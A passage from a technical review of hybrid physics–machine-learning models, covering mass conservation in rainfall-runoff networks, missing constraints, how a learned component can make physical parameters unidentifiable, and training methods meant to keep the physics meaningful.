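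Turbulence specialists have long studied this transfer, so the missing requirement was not new physics. The extra term is the next one in a Taylor series whose first term gives the original formula. Jakhar and colleagues point out that somebody could have derived it decades ago. They say nobody did because the cause of the instability was unclear and most researchers preferred other, stable closures.

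The new formula is also incomplete, as it transfers only about 62% of the energy it should. Adding a third term raises this to 78% but did not clearly improve the simulations. According to the University of Chicago's *Scientists pair AI and human knowledge to tackle notoriously difficult physics question*, the team is working with others to test the formula in ocean simulations, so its value outside idealised flows is still uncertain.

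### Rain that the gauge missed

In other cases the error is in the data rather than the law. Consider a basin that receives 1,000 mm of rain in an average year, of which 400 mm evaporates and 600 mm flows out through the river. Its rain gauge records only 900 mm. Over many years the change in storage is negligible, so a model that strictly conserves water must predict evaporation and flow that add up to 900 mm, which is 100 mm too low.

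The model can predict 500 mm of flow and the correct evaporation, 300 mm of evaporation and the correct flow, or anything in between. Usually only the flow has been measured, so training puts the whole error into evaporation. The model then predicts flow perfectly and its water balance closes exactly, but its evaporation is 25% too low.

But evaporation cannot be negative, so if the gauge had recorded only 500 mm, the predicted flow could not exceed 500 mm. Flow does exceed recorded rain during some storms, as in the two Oregon basins described earlier. Beven (2026), in *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences*, complains that nearly all modelling papers ignore the possibility that such events make the data misleading. He also recalls a 2009 study that corrected the rain in each event by a fitted multiplier. The multipliers ranged from 0.5 to more than 3, which he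 considers physically unrealistic. They compensated for errors in both the model and the gauges, and the fit could not separate the two.

### A network that has to conserve water

Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, built conservation into the memory of an LSTM. Each cell state holds an amount of water, and each day the network goes through three steps:

1. The input gate divides the day's rain among the cells, in fractions that add up to 1.
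2. A redistribution matrix moves water between cells. Each of its columns adds up to 1, so the total does not change.
3. The output gate releases a fraction of the water in each cell and keeps the rest.

The water kept and the water released therefore always add up to the previous storage plus the new rain. Training determines how the fractions kept and released depend on the weather and the current storage.

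Some rain evaporates or seeps away before it reaches the river, so the modeller sets aside part of the network, called a sink, for this water and leaves it out of the predicted flow. Since nobody measures the water in the sink, the water balance only sets an upper limit on the flow, because over many years the river cannot carry more than the recorded rain.

On 447 basins in the United States, the mass-conserving LSTM had a median NSE of 0.744, against 0.763 for an ordinary LSTM and 0.676 for the best conventional model in the comparison. It underestimated the highest 2% of flows by 14.7%, compared with 15.7% for the ordinary LSTM. Hoedt and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, but one percentage point is small relative to an error of about 15%.

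They also broke the conservation rule in each of the three steps in turn. Accuracy fell every time, and it fell most when the redistribution matrix did not conserve. This is some evidence that conservation helps this design. But the test covered only five basins, and disabling one part of a network built around conservation does not show how well a good network designed without it would perform.

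### What strict conservation costs

Beven suggested in 2020 that conservation laws might not help a river model if the data do not balance. That could explain why LSTMs, which do not have to conserve water, predict flow better than conventional models. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested this idea in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (2023), using two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals disagree. They trained an ordinary LSTM and a mass-conserving LSTM on each dataset and calibrated SAC-SMA, a conventional model that conserves water, separately for every basin.

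| Score and rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | SAC-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median NSE, Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Median NSE, NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information, Daymet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information, NLDAS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that strict conservation reduces skill but accounts for only a small part of the gap between networks and conventional models. The NSE results support this conclusion, since conservation explains 0.01 of a gap of 0.12 with Daymet and none of a gap of 0.07 with NLDAS. Mutual information measures how much a prediction reduces the uncertainty about the flow, here for all 530 basins together. By this measure, however, conservation explains about two fifths of the gap, 0.03 of 0.07 with Daymet and 0.02 of 0.05 with NLDAS. Frame and colleagues regard the difference between the two networks as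 an upper bound on the skill lost to conservation, because the networks also differ in other ways.

Whether conserving mass reduced accuracy also depended on the rainfall data. With Daymet data, the ordinary LSTM had the better Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), another score for river-flow predictions, in 323 basins, and the mass-conserving one did in 208. With NLDAS data, the mass-conserving network did better in 282 basins and the ordinary one in 249.

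The test was also fairly easy for the mass-conserving network. SAC-SMA predicted too much flow in the eastern United States when it used Daymet, and Frame and colleagues infer from this that Daymet overestimates the rain there. The network can remove surplus rain through its sink, but it has no source to replace rain that a gauge fails to record. Under-recorded rain is therefore the harder case, and medians over several hundred basins show little about how the network handles it.

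Frame and colleagues doubt that conservation is a good foundation for hydrological theory at the scale of a basin, but they also make the strongest case for enforcing it in models of the whole Earth. Such a model has to pass water from land to sea to air and back, so small losses accumulate. If 1% of 1,000 mm of annual rain disappeared each year, the model would lose a metre of water in a century.

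Beven's main concern is the data rather than conservation. He suspects that flexible networks learn the errors in the measurements along with the behaviour of the river. This hardly matters in flood forecasting, because the same gauges will supply the same errors tomorrow, but it does matter when conditions change. In the example, an ordinary LSTM could learn that the river carries two thirds of the recorded rain, 600 mm out of 900. If a new, accurate gauge then recorded the same rain as 1,000 mm, the LSTM would predict a flow of 667 mm instead of 600. A mass-conserving LSTM with a sink could make the same mistake. Beven wants modellers to look for errors in the data before they fit any model.

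### Adding a source that nobody measured

If the books do not balance, a modeller can add an entry for the difference. The water balance becomes

dS/dt = P + G − ET − Q

where G is an unobserved exchange. It is positive for rain that the gauge missed or groundwater that enters from a neighbouring basin, and negative for water that leaves unseen. With G at 100 mm a year, the model can predict both 400 mm of evaporation and 600 mm of flow. After the installation of an accurate gauge, the modeller can set G to zero again.

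But the equation then constrains the model much less. A model that predicts 400 mm of evaporation and 800 mm of flow also satisfies it if G is 300 mm. If the network can set G to any value, it can make the constraint residual zero for every possible flow, so the equation only defines G.

Limiting G restores part of the constraint, but the modeller then has to know how large the errors can be. Suppose G may not exceed 90 mm, which is 10% of the recorded rain. Evaporation and flow must then add up to between 810 and 990 mm. This excludes the false total of 1,200 mm and also the true total of 1,000 mm.

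The network may also use G to make up for a process missing from the model. In *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) modelled 513 American basins with small mass-conserving units that can include an unobserved exchange of this kind. They classed 360 of the basins as snowy and designed their models to store water as snow as well as in the soil. A model with no snow store could not hold winter precipitation until spring, so it might use G to create water in spring and predict the flow better. The better predictions would not prove that the extra water exists.

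### Conditions too obvious to state

Conservation of energy does not determine which way heat flows. If two equal tanks of water start at 80 °C and 20 °C, a model that predicts 90 °C and 10 °C an hour later still conserves energy. To exclude this prediction, the modeller must add that heat does not flow by itself from the colder tank to the warmer one, a rule few engineers would think to mention to each other.

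Similarly, none of the four laws in Beucler and colleagues' climate network rules out negative precipitation. The researchers suggest enforcing such bounds with output functions that return only positive numbers. This works for the outputs the network predicts directly, but not for those calculated from the conservation equations, which can still be negative if the balance requires it.

One documented case involves snow. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* applies a mass-conserving network to the headwaters of the North Platte River in Colorado, where much of the year's precipitation falls as snow and the river peaks in May and June. The researchers divided the basin into grid cells, each with a fast store, a slow store and a sink, and trained the network only on river flow. It predicted the flow accurately, but snow data showed that it removed winter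 snow from its stores too early instead of keeping it until spring.

Any hydrologist knows that snow mostly stays where it is while the weather is freezing, but a water balance does not include this rule, so the network can send snow to the sink in January as readily as in July. The flow measured at the river gauge may hardly change. If 500 mm of snow falls and 150 mm of it eventually returns to the air, about 350 mm is left for the river, whether the model removes the 150 mm in midwinter or from the soil after the melt. The error matters, however, to a water manager who uses the model's stores to estimate how much snow is still to melt.

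Hoedt and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in one basin. The water in a few cells of their network had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the snow in an established snow model, although the network had never received snow data. Evidently, a network that obeys conservation can learn a realistic snow store, but conservation does not guarantee that it will.

### Looking for what is missing

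Modellers often notice a missing constraint through a pattern in the errors, since random errors should not depend on season or place. Frame and colleagues could trace one such pattern to the data, because SAC-SMA predicted too much flow across the eastern half of the United States with one rainfall dataset and not with the other. However, both of their networks predicted too little flow in a band from Montana to eastern Texas with either dataset. Frame and colleagues note that models of all kinds do poorly there, without identifying a cause. Such a pattern shows that something is missing but gives only a rough idea of what.

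Experts can also examine individual failures. Beven argues that hydrologists would learn most from the basins where even deep learning performs badly, and that most papers pass over them. In the turbulence work, the failure was obvious because the simulations blew up. The researchers found the misplaced snow in Colorado only because they compared the network's internal stores with independent data. Where no such data exist, a failure like this may go unnoticed.

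A model can be tested without measurements in limiting cases, where the right answer is known in advance. For example, the flow from a single store must decline when there is no rain, and two tanks at the same temperature must exchange no heat. Such tests are easy and catch gross errors, but the inadequate turbulence formula passes one that seems demanding. If the velocity varies linearly in space, as in a fluid that rotates like a solid disc, all second and higher derivatives are zero and the Taylor series stops after its first term. The formula is then exact, and the true energy transfer is also zero, so the formula's fault appears only in more complicated flows.

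A more systematic approach is to start with only the conservation law and add one condition at a time. Farmani (2026), in *Scoring Rule-Based LSTM Model for Flow Forecasting*, does this for a single water store, first adding a limit on how much water the soil can hold. This approach can show which conditions on a list improve the predictions, but it cannot identify conditions that nobody has thought of.

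Each of these methods can reveal a missing constraint, but none can prove that the list is complete. A model that passes every test may still violate an unlisted constraint in a situation the tests did not cover. The people who choose the tests often also wrote the list, so both may have the same gaps. A mathematical proof that a model satisfies its constraints cannot show that the list is complete either, because it covers only the listed constraints.

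## How can the learned part override physics that it never violates?

The learned component is supposed to fill the gaps that the constraints leave, but it can also override the physics component. In an override, the learned component determines the prediction and the physics component no longer serves the purpose the modeller intended, even though every constraint still holds. In a river model, for example, the water balance may close every day while the recession parameter k has become an arbitrary number.

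### A correction can absorb any parameter

The simplest case is a model that adds a learned correction g to a physics equation f with an unknown parameter θ:

y = f(x; θ) + g(x)

Suppose θ₁ and g₁ fit the data. Now pick any other value θ₂ and change the correction to

g₂(x) = g₁(x) + f(x; θ₁) − f(x; θ₂)

Then f(x; θ₂) + g₂(x) equals f(x; θ₁) + g₁(x) for every x. The two models make identical predictions and have the same loss, so no amount of data can distinguish θ₁ from θ₂. This only requires the network to represent the difference between the two physics curves, which a flexible network can do very closely. θ is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data cannot determine it uniquely.

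For the single store, suppose someone has measured flows of 3, 5 and 7 mm a day at storages of 60, 100 and 140 mm. Without a correction, only k = 20 days fits. With a correction r added to the flow, every k fits:

| k (days) | Correction r | Flow at 60, 100 and 140 mm | Flow at 300 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 3, 5, 7 | 15 |
| 10 | −S/20 | 3, 5, 7 | 23 |
| 40 | S/40 | 3, 5, 7 | 11 |

The last column assumes that the correction stays constant above 140 mm, because a network's output may level off outside its training range. The three models make identical predictions on the data, but their predictions for a large flood differ by a factor of two.

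Takeishi describes the problem with the profile loss, which is the lowest loss that the network can reach for a given θ:

J(θ) = min over φ of L(θ, φ)

where φ stands for the network's weights. If the network can compensate for every θ, J is flat and has no minimum that would single out a value. Takeishi assumes that θ would be identifiable if someone measured the output of the physics component separately. The fault therefore lies in the combination and not in the physics equation.

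Takeishi's appendix also shows what decides whether J is flat. Let θ₀ be the correct value and φ₀ the weights that go with it. Changing θ₀ to θ while the weights stay at φ₀ raises the loss by some amount D(θ). Retraining the network then lowers it by G(θ), so

J(θ) − J(θ₀) = D(θ) − G(θ)

In the example, changing k from 20 to 10 without a correction gives flows of 6, 10 and 14 mm and a mean squared error of 27.7. A flexible correction removes all of this error, so k = 10 fits as well as k = 20. If r had to be constant, its best value would be −5 mm, which would leave an error of 2.7, and k = 20 would still fit best. Whether the data can determine k therefore depends on how much the network can compensate for a wrong value.

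### Overrides inside a differential equation

The network can also cancel a wrong parameter from inside a differential equation. Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, use a pendulum with friction and an external force. The physics component contains only the ideal pendulum, whose angle φ obeys

d²φ/dt² = −ω² sin φ

and a network N supplies the missing terms. If the model's ω² is too large by c, the network only has to add c·sin φ to what it already supplies, and the motion is the same as before. As Ye and colleagues point out, the pendulum equation can't absorb a change in ω without spoiling the fit, so ω would be identifiable if the equation were complete. In training, however, the more flexible network can overpower it.

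A hard constraint on energy doesn't prevent the learned part from overriding the physics. Suppose a model derives the force on a mass on a spring from the potential energy ½κq² + N(q), where κ is the stiffness, q the displacement and N a network. If the true stiffness is 100 newtons per metre and the model uses 121, then N(q) = −10.5q² corrects the force exactly. The model then conserves energy and predicts the motion perfectly, even though its stiffness is 21% too high.

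### When the network receives the physics output

In a more general design, the network receives the physics output along with the other inputs:

y = g(x, f(x; θ))

Here the network can make θ irrelevant in two ways. It can ignore the physics output and compute y from x alone, which makes the model a pure network with an unused simulation attached. It can also undo the effect of a wrong θ. For example, if f = S/k, a network that multiplies its physics input by k/20 returns S/20 for every k. The prediction then depends entirely on the physics output, but the value of k is still arbitrary.

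The network can ignore the physics only if the input x contains enough information to predict y. A network that receives only the physics model's output, f(x; θ), has to use that output but can still rescale it.

Takeishi tested the general design on measurements from a real wind tunnel, predicting the air pressure in the tunnel from the loads on two fans and the position of a hatch. The physics component was a rough formula for the fans' effect, with one unknown parameter. It left out the hatch and the delays in the tunnel's response. A network transformed the formula's output into the final prediction.

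After ordinary training, the parameter was off by 0.696 on average. Sharpness-aware training, the remedy that Takeishi proposes, reduced this to about 0.02. The prediction error barely changed, from 53 to 51. A modeller who looked only at the predictions would therefore have had little reason to suspect that the parameter was wrong. Repeating the training would not have helped either, because the errors from five random starts were almost the same. (The true value is unknown, so Takeishi used one suggested by the researchers who published the data.)

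### Statisticians had the same problem

Statisticians know this problem from calibration, the fitting of a simulation's unknown parameters to measurements. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, wanted to fit the parameters and correct the simulation's faults at the same time. In simplified notation, their model is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a measurement, η the simulation and ε the measurement error. The discrepancy δ is the difference between reality and the simulation with the true parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan represented δ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is usually set up to favour smooth ones. Using a network for δ instead gives the additive hybrid model from above.

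It has the same weakness. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (Tuo and Wu, 2015) notes that even someone who knows both reality and the simulation perfectly cannot uniquely determine θ and δ.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied the consequences with a "simple machine" that turns effort x into work y. The simulation is y = βx, where the efficiency β is really 0.65. Because of friction, the real machine produces

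y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

which at x = 4 is 2.17 instead of 2.6.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) reports estimates of β made without a discrepancy term. With 11 measurements between x = 0.1 and x = 4, the estimate is 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements, it is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The true value is three standard deviations from the first estimate and more than six from the second, so additional data mainly increase confidence in a wrong answer.

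Adding δ as a Gaussian process with mean zero rightly makes the estimate much less certain. But the uncertainty doesn't shrink as data accumulate, and the estimate still misses 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data are good and improve with more measurements, but those at x = 6 do not improve because all the measurements are below 4.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only after adding realistic knowledge of the discrepancy δ. They required δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. This works because the slope of the real curve at x = 0 is β + δ′(0), so if δ′(0) = 0, β equals that slope, which is 0.65. The modeller must already know that friction hardly matters at very low effort. Measurements of total work can't show this, because they don't separate the ideal machine from its losses.

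Tuo and Wu instead redefine the parameter as the value that brings the simulation closest to reality over the range of interest. This value is usually unique and is a sensible choice for a parameter with no physical meaning. But *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) objects that it can be far from the true value of a physical parameter. For the simple machine, the best-fitting efficiency β is not a property of the machine, because it changes with the range of efforts x tested. It is 0.605 if x runs from 0.1 to 2, 0.565 if x runs from 0.1 to 4, and 0.529 if x runs from 2 to 6.

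Twenty-five years after Kennedy and O'Hagan's paper, there is still no general solution. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), separating the parameters from the discrepancy requires assumptions about the form of the model's error, and in the standard method these assumptions can affect the estimate however much data there is. A hybrid model with a neural network also contains such assumptions, but they are harder to see. They come from the network's architecture, starting weights and training algorithm, which modellers seldom choose for what they imply about the physics.

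### When the network sets a parameter

A correction added to the river flow can create water, so a check of the water balance might detect it. If the network sets k instead, the balance closes by construction, but for the single store this restricts the daily flow very little.

In daily steps, the flow is Q = S/k. To produce any flow greater than zero and no larger than S, the network only has to return

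k = S/Q

Suppose the store holds 100 mm, nothing evaporates, and the flow that would best fit the data is 4 mm on the first day and 20 mm on the second, with 14 mm of rain in between:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage before outflow | 100 mm | 96 + 14 = 110 mm |
| Wanted flow | 4 mm | 20 mm |
| k that produces it | 100/4 = 25 days | 110/20 = 5.5 days |
| Storage after outflow | 96 mm | 90 mm |

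The network can just as easily produce the two flows in the opposite order. With k = 5, the store releases 20 mm on the first day and keeps 80 mm. The rain raises this to 94 mm, and k = 23.5 then gives a flow of 4 mm. Both versions release 24 mm in total and leave 90 mm in the store. Both therefore satisfy the water balance, so checking it cannot show whether the flood came on the first day or the second.

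Conservation does limit the total flow, because any water that has not left must still be in the store. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues capped k at 500, so the store must release at least 1/500 of its contents at each step and water cannot pile up forever. Over many years, the flow must roughly equal rain minus evaporation.

The network partly controls even this total, because it also multiplies evaporation by a factor between 0 and 1.5. If 1,000 mm of rain falls in a year and the evaporation record totals 400 mm, the model can evaporate anything from 0 to 600 mm, as long as the store holds enough water. The long-term flow can therefore be anything from 400 to 1,000 mm a year.

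To choose k = S/Q, the network needs to know the storage S, which is not one of its inputs, but S follows from past weather and past values of k, so a network with a long enough memory can estimate it. A network that can predict the flow by itself should then be able to make nearly the same predictions through the store.

If k is limited to the narrower range mentioned earlier, 10 to 40 days, the store can release at most 11 mm on the second day. But if the river really carried 20 mm, this limit would make the prediction worse. The modeller has to know how much k can vary in reality, just as Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan had to know how the friction losses behave.

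### A good score from an implausible model

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested how far such an override goes. They had an LSTM set the daily parameters of two other physics components, in addition to the single store described earlier, for the same 669 British basins.

The more realistic one was the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), a slightly altered version of HBV. It has eight parameters and five stores, for snow, soil, fast flow, interflow (water that moves sideways through the ground) and baseflow (the slow supply from groundwater). They made the other, which they called NonSense, by deliberately rearranging the SHM implausibly. They removed the fast-flow store and sent all water through the baseflow store, then the interflow store and finally the soil, so rain had to pass through the groundwater before it reached the soil.

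They also calibrated the physics components without a network. For the SHM, they did this separately for each basin with two standard methods and kept the better result. The median NSE values were:

| Physics component | Without a network | With an LSTM setting the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None (LSTM only) | – | 0.87 |

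Acuña Espinoza and colleagues expected the single store to lower the score because it contains almost no hydrology, but it nearly matched the LSTM, as the calculation with k = S/Q suggests it should. The NonSense hybrid outperformed the calibrated SHM in 60% of the basins. The scores of the three physics components differ by up to 0.25 on their own but by only 0.06 with an LSTM, where the single store moves ahead of the SHM. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore advise against using the scores of such hybrids to decide which description of a basin is right.

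However, the learned part did not completely override the physics in the NonSense model. The drop from 0.87 to 0.80 means that the squared error rose by roughly half, from 0.13 to 0.20 of the variance of the flow. During training, the parameters that control the delay in the baseflow and interflow stores moved to the lower ends of their allowed ranges, so that water would pass through both stores as quickly as possible. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues think that wider ranges might have raised the score further. The physics component still had some influence, through both its equations and the limits on its parameters.

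The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Each score comes from a single training run, and the pure LSTM and the hybrids differed in training and in how much past weather the LSTM received. The gap of 0.02 between the single store and the SHM may be due to chance or to the evaporation factor, which the SHM lacks.

Human interference could have favoured the networks, because the SHM does not represent reservoirs or water transfers. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 60 basins with nearly natural flow that were large enough for daily data to capture their changes in flow. The pattern was much the same. The hybrids scored 0.87 with the SHM, 0.88 with the single store and 0.82 with NonSense, while the LSTM scored 0.88 and the calibrated SHM 0.76.

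### Where the water balance could not be overridden

In a minority of basins, the physics component prevented the network from predicting well. The hybrid with the SHM had a negative NSE in 44 of the 669 basins, compared with three for the LSTM.

Of these 44 basins, 37 were also the ones where the calibrated SHM did worst. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect errors in the input data, such as biased rainfall or evaporation. If so, the water balance would keep the hybrid from correcting the error, as may have happened in the two Oregon basins. The evidence is indirect because nobody checked the rain gauges in these basins. Pipes or canals that carry water into or out of a basin could cause the same failures.

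Either way, the failures are consistent with the two-day example. The network could change the timing of outflow from the basin, but it had far less control over the total amount of water that left.

### Did the soil store still represent soil?

A network flexible enough to replace the physics may not do so when the physics is good. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the hybrid with the SHM by examining a quantity not used in training.

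The hybrid model was trained only on river flow, but its soil store should also rise and fall with the moisture in real soil. The store's median correlation with soil moisture in ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past conditions on land, was 0.86. Its correlation with the soil store of the calibrated SHM was 0.96. The LSTM had apparently learned to operate this store much as hydrologists intended.

But other results in the same study weaken the first comparison. The correlation with ERA5-Land was 0.82 with the single store and 0.85 with the NonSense model. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues explain that soil moisture depends strongly on rain and evaporation, which all the models receive as inputs. Almost any store that fills when it rains and empties when it is dry will follow the same pattern. A correlation of 0.86 is therefore hardly evidence that the SHM's structure is right, or that the hybrid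 needs it.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether the amount of water is right. A store that always holds twice as much as it should has the same correlation with the measurements as a correct one.

The correlation of 0.96 with the calibrated SHM is better evidence, because it compares the same store with and without the network. It shows that the network left the store's behaviour largely intact. The store may still be unrealistic, since the calibrated SHM's own correlation with ERA5-Land was only 0.86, no better than the hybrid's.

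A pure network can supply the same information. Lees and colleagues (2022), whose results Acuña Espinoza and colleagues use for comparison, trained a simple additional model to estimate soil moisture from the cell states of an LSTM. The estimates had a median correlation of 0.90 with ERA5-Land. This method needs some soil-moisture data for training, while the hybrid provides an estimate without any. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues consider this access to unmeasured quantities their hybrid's only remaining advantage over the LSTM.

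### Parameters that change from day to day

How much the parameters vary over time also indicates how much the network intervenes. If the SHM described a basin perfectly, its parameters would be constant. The network can influence the flow only through these parameters, so it has to vary them to correct any fault in the equations.

The soil store shows how such a correction works. The water that leaves it is

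outflow = inflow · (s/s_max)^β

where s is the water in the soil, s_max the most it can hold, and β controls how quickly the outflow increases as the soil fills. If the soil is half full and 10 mm of water arrives, β = 1 lets 5 mm through and β = 2 lets through 2.5 mm. The network can therefore halve the outflow without removing any water from the balance, because the rest stays in the soil.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues plotted four parameters over time for two basins. In the first, s_max and β followed the seasons, rising when the river was low and falling when it was high. In the second, most of the parameters rose and fell rapidly. The hybrid had an NSE of 0.90 in the second basin, compared with 0.73 for the calibrated SHM, a gain four times as large as in the first basin. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute the rapid changes to the network compensating for faults in the SHM. Two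 basins are too few to show whether faster changes generally accompany larger gains.

Parameters can change without the learned part overriding the physics. Water moves more slowly through dry soil, so it makes physical sense that the baseflow store drained faster in wet seasons. The growth in the soil's total capacity every summer is harder to explain physically. Plotting the parameters isn't enough to distinguish real changes in the basin from compensation for a missing process, especially if both follow the seasons.

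Acuña Espinoza and colleagues conclude that the network "partially" compromises the physical meaning of the model. They doubt that more detailed physics would solve the problem. A model with more stores has fewer faults for the network to correct, but it also has more parameters for the network to vary. They think a sufficiently complex set of stores with parameters that depend on the weather would end up much like an LSTM.

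## Can training keep the physics in use?

If many parameter values fit the data equally well, prediction error alone does not favor the physical one. Researchers have tried to make training favor it by adding a term to the loss function, changing the training procedure or restricting what the network can do.

### Keep the correction small

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, introduced APHYNITY, a method for models that add a network g to a physics equation f with an unknown parameter θ. In simplified notation, it minimises

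mean of [y − f(x; θ) − g(x)]² + λ · mean of g(x)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Deep learning for spatio-temporal forecasting* (2022), the aim is for the physics to explain as much of the data as possible and the network only the rest.

In the earlier river example, recession parameters (k) of 10, 20 and 40 days all fitted the measured flows once a network corrected the prediction. The mean squared correction was 27.7 for k = 10, zero for k = 20 and 6.9 for k = 40, so penalising it selects 20 days, the correct value. But the physics equation in that example was complete, and modellers usually add a network because their equation is incomplete.

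Suppose the truth is y = x + x² and the physics component is θx. The physical value of θ is 1, and x² is an effect that the experts left out. For any θ, the best g under the penalty is (x + x² − θx)/(1 + λ), and the total loss is then

λ/(1 + λ) · mean of (x + x² − θx)²

Whatever the value of λ, training therefore selects the θ that would fit best without a network. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is

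θ = mean of x(x + x²) / mean of x² = (1/3 + 1/4)/(1/3) = 1.75

When θ = 1.75, the full correction is x² − 0.75x, which has a mean square of 0.0125. The true correction, x², has a mean square of 0.2. The smallest correction therefore occurs with the wrong parameter, because x² is close to a straight line between 0 and 1 and the physics component fits most of it.

If x runs from −1 to 1 instead, the mean of x · x² is zero, so the same calculation gives θ = 1. When the physics is proportional to θ, choosing the smallest correction gives the true parameter only if the missing effect is uncorrelated with the physics term over the range of the data.

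Two of Takeishi's experiments illustrate the difference. In one, the physics component leaves out a pendulum's friction. Friction depends on the pendulum's velocity, and the pull of gravity depends on its angle. Because the pendulum passes through each angle in both directions, friction and the pull of gravity are almost uncorrelated. The penalty reduced the error in the frequency, whose true value is 0.667, from 0.020 to 0.0004.

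The other experiment uses a Duffing oscillator, whose displacement v obeys

d²v/dt² + αv − βv³ = 0

with α and β both equal to 1. The physics component contains αv but not the cubic term, which is strongly correlated with v. For displacements spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the smallest correction would give α = 0.85. In the experiment, the error in α with this penalty was 0.19. Takeishi doesn't explain this failure, but the calculation shows that the penalty itself can cause an error of about that size.

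The penalty also made the pendulum predictions much worse, with an error of 0.43 compared with 0.09 after ordinary training. This is probably because the penalty makes the network's correction too small. Under the formula for g, a network trained with λ = 1, for example, supplies only half of the correction the model needs. A modeller can fix this by holding θ constant and retraining the network without the penalty.

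### Two conditions with the same answer

Requiring the correction to be orthogonal to the effect of the parameter avoids this shrinking. The condition is

mean of g(x) · ∂f/∂θ = 0

where ∂f/∂θ is the rate at which the physics output changes with θ. The network can then no longer imitate a small change in the parameter. For the physics component θx, the derivative is simply x. The correction x² − 0.75x meets the condition, because 1/4 − 0.75/3 = 0, but the true correction x² does not. Orthogonality therefore also gives θ = 1.75, although with a correction of the full size.

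Hassaballa and Lazar (2026), in *PE-MHL*, instead hold the physics parameters close to an earlier fit. They first fit the physics component alone, which gives a value θ₀*. They then add a small network and train both parts with the loss

mean squared prediction error + λ · ‖θ₀ − θ₀*‖²

If errors remain, the method adds further small networks in the same way, with a penalty that keeps all earlier components near their previous values. In a test with a cubic polynomial in place of real physics, training without the penalty made the polynomial and the network offset each other. Their sum fitted the data, but neither had a meaningful shape. With the penalty, the polynomial stayed close to its original fit and the network learned the remaining error.

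Hassaballa and Lazar prove that adding a network never increases the training error if its last layer starts from a least-squares fit to the remaining errors, but their proof does not address whether the model recovers the true parameters. In the example with y = x + x², the first fit gives θ = 1.75 and the penalty keeps it there. O'Hagan's first fit for the simple machine also gave the wrong value, an efficiency of 0.562 instead of 0.65.

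On a small laboratory helicopter, the modular model had a mean squared test error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ for a single large network. In a simulated system, the modular model did better than the large network on two kinds of input signal and worse on a third. When a step in the input drove the output beyond the training range, the modular model settled at 3.79 and the large network at 3.85, while the true value was 4. The large network is built differently, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of the penalty. But the penalty is meant to limit changes to the earlier components, and they hardly changed in the simulated test.

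### Compare with the network switched off

A penalty on g requires the correction to be a separate term. For models in which the network transforms the physics output, Takeishi and Kalousis (2021) proposed a different penalty, which Takeishi describes. It measures the gap between the full model h and a reduced version h′ with the network disabled:

prediction error + λ · mean of [h(x) − h′(x)]²

In an additive model, the gap is g, so the two penalties are the same. They differ for the river model in which a network multiplies the physics output S/k by k/20. The full model returns S/20 for every k, while the reduced model returns S/k, so the gap is zero only at k = 20.

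The modeller has to choose the form of the reduced model. If the physics output is an angle and the prediction is an image, for instance, the reduced model still needs a way to turn the angle into an image. Takeishi uses a fitted linear map when the physics output and the prediction have different dimensions. In the river example, such a map could multiply by k/20 itself, which would make the gap zero for every k.

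One of Takeishi's tests of this penalty used the wind tunnel described earlier. The unknown parameter lies between 0 and 1 and has a reference value of 0.7, so the error of 0.696 after ordinary training means the estimate was close to zero. The gap penalty reduced the error to 0.044. But for a pendulum recorded only as images, the error fell only from 0.122 to 0.117.

### Prefer weights that need little precision

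Takeishi's sharpness-aware method needs no reduced model. Its hypothesis is that a good θ leaves the network a task with a short description. The description length is the number of bits needed to record the weights and the remaining errors. Recording a weight takes one decimal place if it can change by 0.1 without spoiling the fit, but about three if a change of 0.001 spoils it.

Formally, let q be a probability distribution over the network's weights φ and p a distribution chosen before training. For each θ, one looks for the q that minimises

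average of L(θ, φ) over q + KL(q ‖ p)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from p and corresponds to the amount of information needed to record the weights. If a wrong θ fits the data only with finely tuned weights, nearby weights give a high loss and raise the average.

Calculating this average is impractical for a large network, so Takeishi minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Apart from terms that account for the limited amount of data and the spread of q, this worst loss is an upper bound on the average. Each training step has four parts:

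1. Find the direction in which a change in the weights raises the loss fastest.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in that direction and leave θ where it is.
3. Calculate the gradients for θ and the weights at this point.
4. Return to the original weights and use these gradients for the update.

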